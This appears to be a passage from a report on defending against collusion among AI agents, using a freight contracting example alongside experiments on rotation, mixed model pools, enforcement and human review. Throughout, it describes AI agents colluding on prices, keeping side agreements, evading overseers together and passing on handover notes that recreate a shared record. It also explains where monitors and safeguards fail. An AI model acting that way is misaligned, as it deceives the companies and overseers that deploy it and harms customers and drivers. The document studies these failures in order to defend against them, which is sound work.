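Governments have long moved officials between posts to prevent bribery. When the German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive offices, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn. They played 30 rounds as firms or officials. A firm could send an official up to 9 talers, an experimental currency, and the official received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that gave the firm 20 more talers, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

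In some sessions each firm stayed paired with the same official, and in others a lottery re-paired them every round. With the lottery, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of harmful decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials were also less likely to reciprocate when a firm offered a bribe.

The lottery drew from groups of only three firms and three officials, but the players didn't know the groups were that small. Three partners over 30 rounds would be far too few to prevent reciprocity if players could recognise one another, so anonymity, or the belief that the pool was larger, probably explains much of the effect. Bribery also continued at a lower level, because some people return a favour even to a stranger. Most later experiments also found that rotation makes officials less likely to reciprocate, but it did not discourage firms from offering bribes in all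 of them.

Rotation may also come too late. In an experiment where people could keep choosing each other over more productive partners, Murray found that random rotation slowed the formation of new alliances but did not break up existing ones. The freight companies should therefore start the lottery before their agents have a history together, or erase that history when the lottery begins.

The best evidence on randomly assigned overseers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings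 above the limit, while independent checks found 59%.

For about half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- A lottery chose each plant's auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

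False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the choice of auditors.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the lottery, because each plant received the whole package. They do have non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the lottery, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would rehire them, and they might not be able to afford to take the measurements without the higher fee.

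The old rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but audits were still unreliable. The plants chose each new auditor and could look for one known to be lenient. A reputation for leniency works like the agents' shared record, since it lets strangers reward each other for past favours. The freight companies should therefore draw their guardian by lot and pay it from a joint fund. If they took turns choosing one, every guardian would have a reason to please its next employer.

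### Partners that think alike

The discussion so far has assumed that each new partner decides independently. But if a lottery pairs 100 copies of one model, an agent's new partner is likely to make the same choice it does. As explained earlier, copies may keep a side agreement even if they never expect to meet again, as long as the chance that the partner makes the same choice is above one third. If the rest of the pool would do favours anyway, copies of one model reach that threshold when the model runs just over a third of the agents.

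There is plenty of evidence that agents on the same model choose alike. In addition to the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same name for a branch of code, Anthropic describes agents in a writing workshop that gave their first stories the same title in several runs, although nobody had suggested a subject. When a group of agents could build anything they liked, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Choosing alike doesn't always produce collusion, though. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy, but then all defected at once and lowered their own rewards. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

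Using several model families seems a natural remedy. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested it with the cheapest current models from four developers. In each market, four agents set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. All four ran on one model, two ran on each of two models, or each ran on a different model. Lee repeated each arrangement 20 times and scored the agents' profits so that 0 was the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

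| Models running the four sellers | Profit score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

On average, mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market was mixed. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed where they stopped, so a market with two Gemini agents tended to settle at a high price. GPT scored low because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because it competed.

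Prices in the market with one agent from each developer averaged close to the competitive level, though 3 of its 20 runs ended near the monopoly level. This was the clearest benefit of mixing, and the effects for individual pairs of models were statistically weak. Lee kept the same four sellers together throughout each run, so the experiment tested mixing without random pairing.

An earlier test supports the same conclusion. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) compared pairs of sellers on GPT, Grok and Gemini models and found that pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs on the same model. Keppo and colleagues had more success reducing collusion by pairing a language model with a different kind of algorithm. They suggest that a Q-learning agent can't interpret the cooperative signals in a language model's prices. Two language models from rival companies may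 be too similar for pairing them to reduce collusion. A company that relies on a mixed pool should test its particular mixture, because adding a second model can make collusion worse.

Lee's results also cast doubt on the argument for random pairing, which assumes that agents keep a side agreement because they fear punishment. But after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their prices in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents priced slightly below their partners and earned more, and the partners mostly let them. If agents keep prices high with so little retaliation, removing the threat of it may not bring prices down.

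### What a lottery costs

Agents that stay with one task can become better at it. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient per flaw. But only 12 flaws were found by both, so the group found many that the separate agents missed. Repeatedly moving these agents to random new partners and projects would probably have interrupted their specialisation.

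Random pairing also removes the reason for honest favours. Suppose the warehouse keeps a dock open for a late truck, and the carrier finds room for an urgent load the following week. Both companies gain, but each favour depends on the other side remembering it. If the agents' gains are in the same proportion as in the side agreement, any pool large enough to end the collusion will also end these favours.

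The companies can recover some of what they lose by writing useful favours into the contract, with a fee for the open dock and a price for the urgent load. A court will enforce those terms between strangers. The agents can't take their side agreement to court, because they would have to reveal it. Random pairing therefore hurts the companies least on routine loads whose terms a contract can spell out, and most on unusual loads that need goodwill.

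Every new agent also needs a briefing. Abbink mentions the cost of training rotated officials, which his experiment left out. An AI agent can read the file in seconds, but its predecessor could use a handover note to tell it which counterparties are "easy to work with". That would recreate the shared record, so fixed code should compile the briefing from contracts and delivery data.

### When the lottery stops working

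Random pairing does little to prevent unintended evasion. If the carrier's agent loses points whenever a query delays a contract, it will lose them with every partner, and a new partner under the same pressure will give in too, as the replacement agents usually did in Cahyono's code-checking experiment. Random pairing could even spread a bad habit, since an agent that has stopped querying heavy loads would set an example for 100 partners instead of one. The companies would do better to change how they score the agents.

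Random pairing is designed for self-interested evasion, where it can work without anyone detecting the collusion or paying for a confession. It needs a pool of agents that is large relative to the number of contracts each agent expects, and the agents must be unable to recognise or warn each other. These conditions are hard to maintain for freight, because a contract has to name a warehouse and a route. More capable agents will be better at recognising a partner from such details, and perhaps at sustaining the contagion strategy. Fixed code should draw the pairs, and the agents should be unable to predict or influence the draw.

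When agents work together to evade oversight, choosing their counterparties at random achieves almost nothing, because they can evade it with any partner. Choosing overseers at random can still help if some of them are loyal. Suppose that one overseer in ten doesn't share the agents' goal, and that one overseer is picked at random for each contract. Over 12 contracts, there is a 72% chance that at least one goes to a loyal overseer. This works even if the agents trust each other, but somebody has to make sure that the pool contains overseers they haven't won over, and the surest way is to include some people.

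## How the safeguards support and undermine one another

A lottery among overseers does not make any of them loyal, and each of the other safeguards has a similar gap that something else has to fill. A retailer and a carrier that install all five do not get five separate protections, because some safeguards depend on or interfere with others.

### What each safeguard needs

The value of rewarding agents for reporting collusion depends heavily on whether the reports reach someone who reads them. Google DeepMind's agents sent their complaints about cheating to an address that nobody monitored during the run. Suppose that, with a reward, a freight agent reports collusion in 70% of cases, the message reaches the right office 90% of the time, and somebody there reads it properly half the time. The reward then exposes about 32% of the collusion (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5). A reward large enough to make every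 agent report would raise this only to 45%, while properly reading every report that arrives would raise it to 63%.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Where that can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | An honest summary | Records that the agents cannot alter |
| Inspectable channel | Someone who can act on what it shows | The manager's power to hold contracts at the gate |
| Mediator | Refusals that count | A gate that voids any contract the mediator refused |
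| Reporting reward | A reader, evidence and lasting identities | A monitored channel, physical records and a ledger of companies |
| Random pairing | Agents that cannot warn each other | Limits on what agents can send and see |

Caps depend on lasting identities as much as rewards do, because an agent that returns under a new name starts again with a total of zero and no fines. The gate and the records support most of the other safeguards, so the companies should build these two first and worry most about losing them.

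One safeguard can also reduce the reward that another must offer. The freight agents' arrangement is worth 20 to each of them, so a reward for confessing must exceed 20. If a lottery sent half of each agent's later contracts to strangers who do no favours, the arrangement would be worth 11: 2 now, plus half of the 18 that would have followed. This partial lottery would not end the side agreement by itself, but it would nearly halve the reward needed for a confession.

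### Where they get in each other's way

Open records are useful to cartels as well as overseers. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the actual prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. Until then the firms had posted rigid list prices and given confidential discounts. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices of the published grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Construction was recovering at the time, but the industry had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when it produced over 50% more than in 1994, it used only about 41% of its capacity. Albaek and colleagues conclude that publication let firms compete less hard, probably because each could now see whether its rivals were discounting. The authority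 stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

A dashboard showing every freight agent's queries and penalty claims could have the same effect. It would help managers find side agreements faster, but it would also let the agents see sooner which of them had stopped honouring one. European regulators faced a similar problem when container shipping lines announced price rises in advance. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the European Commission made the lines stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, but did not fine them. The freight companies should likewise keep the dashboard from their agents, and give an agent that needs market figures only delayed averages.

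Anonymous pairing conflicts with fines, because nobody can fine an agent without knowing which one it was. As with the caps, the ledger can keep real names that the agents never see. An agent that wants to report its partner gives the contract number, and fixed code looks up the company. But the safeguards then depend heavily on one ledger, and a leak would end the anonymity and might expose past reporters.

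Random pairing also scatters the evidence across partners' files. Twelve unclaimed penalties look bad in one file, but if an agent has 100 partners, they may appear as a single lapse in each of twelve files. Each agent's monthly count should therefore cover all its partners.

Limits on what agents can say to each other can also block reports of collusion. If an agent can only fill in a form with rounded prices and pickup times, it has nowhere to report that its counterpart has proposed forgetting about a late truck. Idowu and colleagues warn that such restrictions could therefore weaken leniency programmes. Each agent needs a separate way to message a person without other agents reading it.

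### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers call the use of several overlapping protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

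Suppose that each of the five freight safeguards misses 30% of harmful side agreements. If the misses are independent, all five miss 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But suppose there is also a chance *c* of some common cause that defeats all five. The share that gets through is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3⁵,

which is about 10% when *c* is 10%.

| Arrangement | Side agreements that get through |
|---|---|
| Five independent safeguards | 0.24% |
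| Two independent safeguards | 9% |
| Five safeguards, 10% chance of a common cause | 10.2% |
| Six safeguards, 10% chance of a common cause | 10.1% |
| Five safeguards, 5% chance of a common cause | 5.2% |

Two safeguards with no weakness in common miss fewer problems than five that share one. Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness prevents almost no further misses, while halving the chance that this weakness makes all the safeguards fail together roughly halves the number of misses.

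Extra layers also add false alarms. If each of the five independently flags 5% of harmless requests by mistake, a harmless request has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being flagged at least once. About 44 of the 195 harmless requests in the manager's hour would be flagged, but she has time to study only ten, so the extra layers would wear out the person they all depend on.

The companies can use planted cases to measure how much the safeguards' misses overlap. Suppose two safeguards each miss 30 cases out of 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 9 of the same cases. If they share 25 misses, the second safeguard catches only 5 of the 30 cases that got past the first, even though it catches 70 of the 100 on its own.

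### Likely common causes

The same model may be at work in every role: negotiating the contract, summarising it, guarding the driver's interests and auditing reports. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far copies of a model repeat each other's mistakes. If the errors of *n* agents have an average correlation *ρ*, the group is worth about

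*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. Copies of one small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70 on questions with one right and one wrong answer, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. A market of ten did no better than one agent alone, and nor did a market of forty. Across four model families the correlation averaged 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. By the same formula, five checkers on one model are worth about 1.3 and five on different models about 1.9.

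These figures come from small models and from questions built around popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the overlap. The formula also describes how much a group gains by pooling its judgments, so the chance that every checker misses the same bad contract could be higher or lower than it suggests. More hopefully, giving the copies distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the 0.40 between different models.

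Larger models from rival laboratories also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would explain, and concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable, even after allowing for their greater accuracy. If that trend continues, adding a second supplier's model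 will provide less protection each year.

Adding a component that isn't a language model should help more. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system run by AI agents, warns that correlated errors could turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". Its agents use fixed calculations to build their portfolios, so correlated errors are mainly a danger where one model judges the results. In the freight system, the depot scale and the price-comparison code serve the same purpose as those calculations.

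Even safeguards that run on fixed code can fail together if they all rely on one log. Suppose the depot scale reads 10% too low, so the summary shows a legal load for an overloaded truck. The guardian then passes the truck, and the monthly counts look normal. A witness that honestly reports the overload loses its deposit, because the audit uses the same scale. This can happen without any attack. The companies need at least one record with a different origin, such as repair bills, a roadside weighing or the driver's own account.

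The last common cause is the manager herself. She approves contracts, reads alerts, answers reports and settles disputes about the guardian's refusals, so a busy week weakens all of these at once. Reports should go to someone else, ideally someone who doesn't gain from contracts closing. When her queue is full, new contracts should wait instead of going through, though this rule will be hard to follow.

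### Rules in a prompt and rules with consequences

Few experiments test a whole system of safeguards. The closest is *Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, which combined public records, lasting identities and penalties, but no human approval, reporting or random pairing. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make in a Cournot market, where the price falls as total output rises. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each taking one product. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far their specialisation and concentration exceeded the levels expected under competition.

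Each of the three conditions had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT, Grok and Gemini models. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a notice that prohibited collusion and market division and mentioned possible monitoring, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it. In the third, fixed code checked the published quantities and applied penalties from a public list, which the paper calls a governance graph. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that stopped dividing the market could recover their standing.

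| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced outside the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the mean score in all six pairings, while the written rule made no reliable difference. The paper's explanation is that collusion stops being worthwhile when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain. The threat alone was not enough, since the code issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty or warning.

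The main limit is that nobody tasked the agents with defeating the enforcement. They were told to maximise long-run profit, which gave them a reason to avoid fines, but they could not message each other and had not been trained to find loopholes. *Institutional AI* leaves tests of threshold gaming to later work. Its results are good evidence that the enforcement works against unintended evasion, some evidence that it works against agents that weigh penalties, and no evidence about agents that evade together.

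The score may also overstate how well the enforcement worked, because it uses the same two measures that the code policed. Each firm's notice advised it to diversify across products. Two firms that split both products evenly and jointly held back output would get a low score but might still overcharge their customers. Total profits did fall by 16% compared with no rule, but fines account for some of the drop.

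Written rules have worked in another study that used one of the same models. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. In *Institutional AI*, by contrast, the written rule raised GPT-5 Mini's mean score from 2.93 to 3.60. The games may explain the difference. An agent that sets prices can obey by charging less, but one that makes product A for $40 and product B for $50 has an ordinary reason to specialise, and its notice also included an instruction to maximise its own profit. The pricing study had only five runs per condition, so its result needs repeating. Still, a written rule is easy to add to a prompt, so the freight companies should include one and assume that it might not work.

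Neither experiment shows what sustained the collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how its rival then behaved in the two markets. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that is enforcing a cartel will cut its price too. Only one of nine untrained models in the pricing game did this. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different opponents, which produced two kinds of agent. One kind matched price cuts and the other ignored them, but both could earn the same cartel profits when paired with their own copies.

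Those two kinds need different safeguards. Random pairing may do little against agents that don't retaliate, as Lee's pricing results also suggested. For those agents, the companies should change the scores or penalise the outcome. To run the same test on their freight agents, the companies could make a copy of one agent claim a late penalty and watch what the other does next.

### What people cost

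Fixed code can log a message, update a cap or draw a partner by lot in well under a second, but a manager's approval takes minutes or hours. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on safeguards that involve people. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the ten that go on return with a full catch, so fewer will turn back next time.

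In the freight example, one contract in 40 is harmful and does $1,000 of damage. A careful review that catches 80% of these prevents an average of $20 of damage per contract, so it is worth having if the manager's time and the delay cost $11. But if $700 of the damage falls on the driver and other motorists, the review saves the two companies only $6 and still costs them $11. A rival that skips the review can charge less, although each contract it handles leaves everyone together $9 worse off on average.

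Knowing about the harm doesn't solve this. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that know that replacing workers reduces the spending they all depend on, and finds that they still automate more than is best for them as a group. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test dilemmas for AI models, includes one in which two rival AI companies would both do well by phasing in automation, but each fears being undercut if it alone goes slowly. Both papers concern jobs rather than approvals, and neither measures how much business a firm loses by keeping people involved. The incentive is similar, though, because each firm keeps the savings and bears only part of the harm.

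Dropping the expensive safeguards may also leave the remaining ones more alike. Dung and Mai tentatively compared seven ways to align AI systems. The three that were easiest to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses, and the two with the fewest weaknesses had the highest "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe. Similarly, a freight company that cut its human reviewers and kept its AI checkers would save money, but its remaining safeguards might share most of their weaknesses.

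A rule requiring every carrier to review certain contracts would remove the advantage of skipping the review. It works only if it covers all the competitors and somebody enforces it, and a company can satisfy a badly written rule by having a manager approve everything in two seconds. Approvals like that are less likely to protect a company from liability. If the companies had to pay the $700, the review would save them the full $20, and they would have a reason to look for something cheaper and better, such as another scale. But victims can sue only if they know what happened and can trace it to a company able to pay. A driver hurt by an overloaded truck might manage that, but thousands of customers who each overpaid by a dollar probably would not. Rules therefore make sense for severe harm and for harm that is hard to trace, and liability makes sense for most of the rest.

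Waiting for a human check sometimes does more harm than good, even when the effects on everyone are counted. A delay can ruin a refrigerated load of medicine, for example. The check may also add very little, as it did after Claude Code's automatic classifier had already stopped most of the dangerous commands. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that chooses whether to act or ask while a person chooses whether to oversee it, on the grounds that people can't monitor every decision in real time and an agent that always waits is impractical.

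If only one routine renewal in 400 were harmful, the same careful review would prevent an average of $2 of damage at a cost of $11. The companies have to estimate that rate from random reviews, because the agents benefit from a low figure and a tired manager's approvals prove little. Once they have good evidence that the rate is this low, they should let those renewals through under a cap. A law requiring a signature on each one would fill the manager's queue with the contracts that least need her attention.
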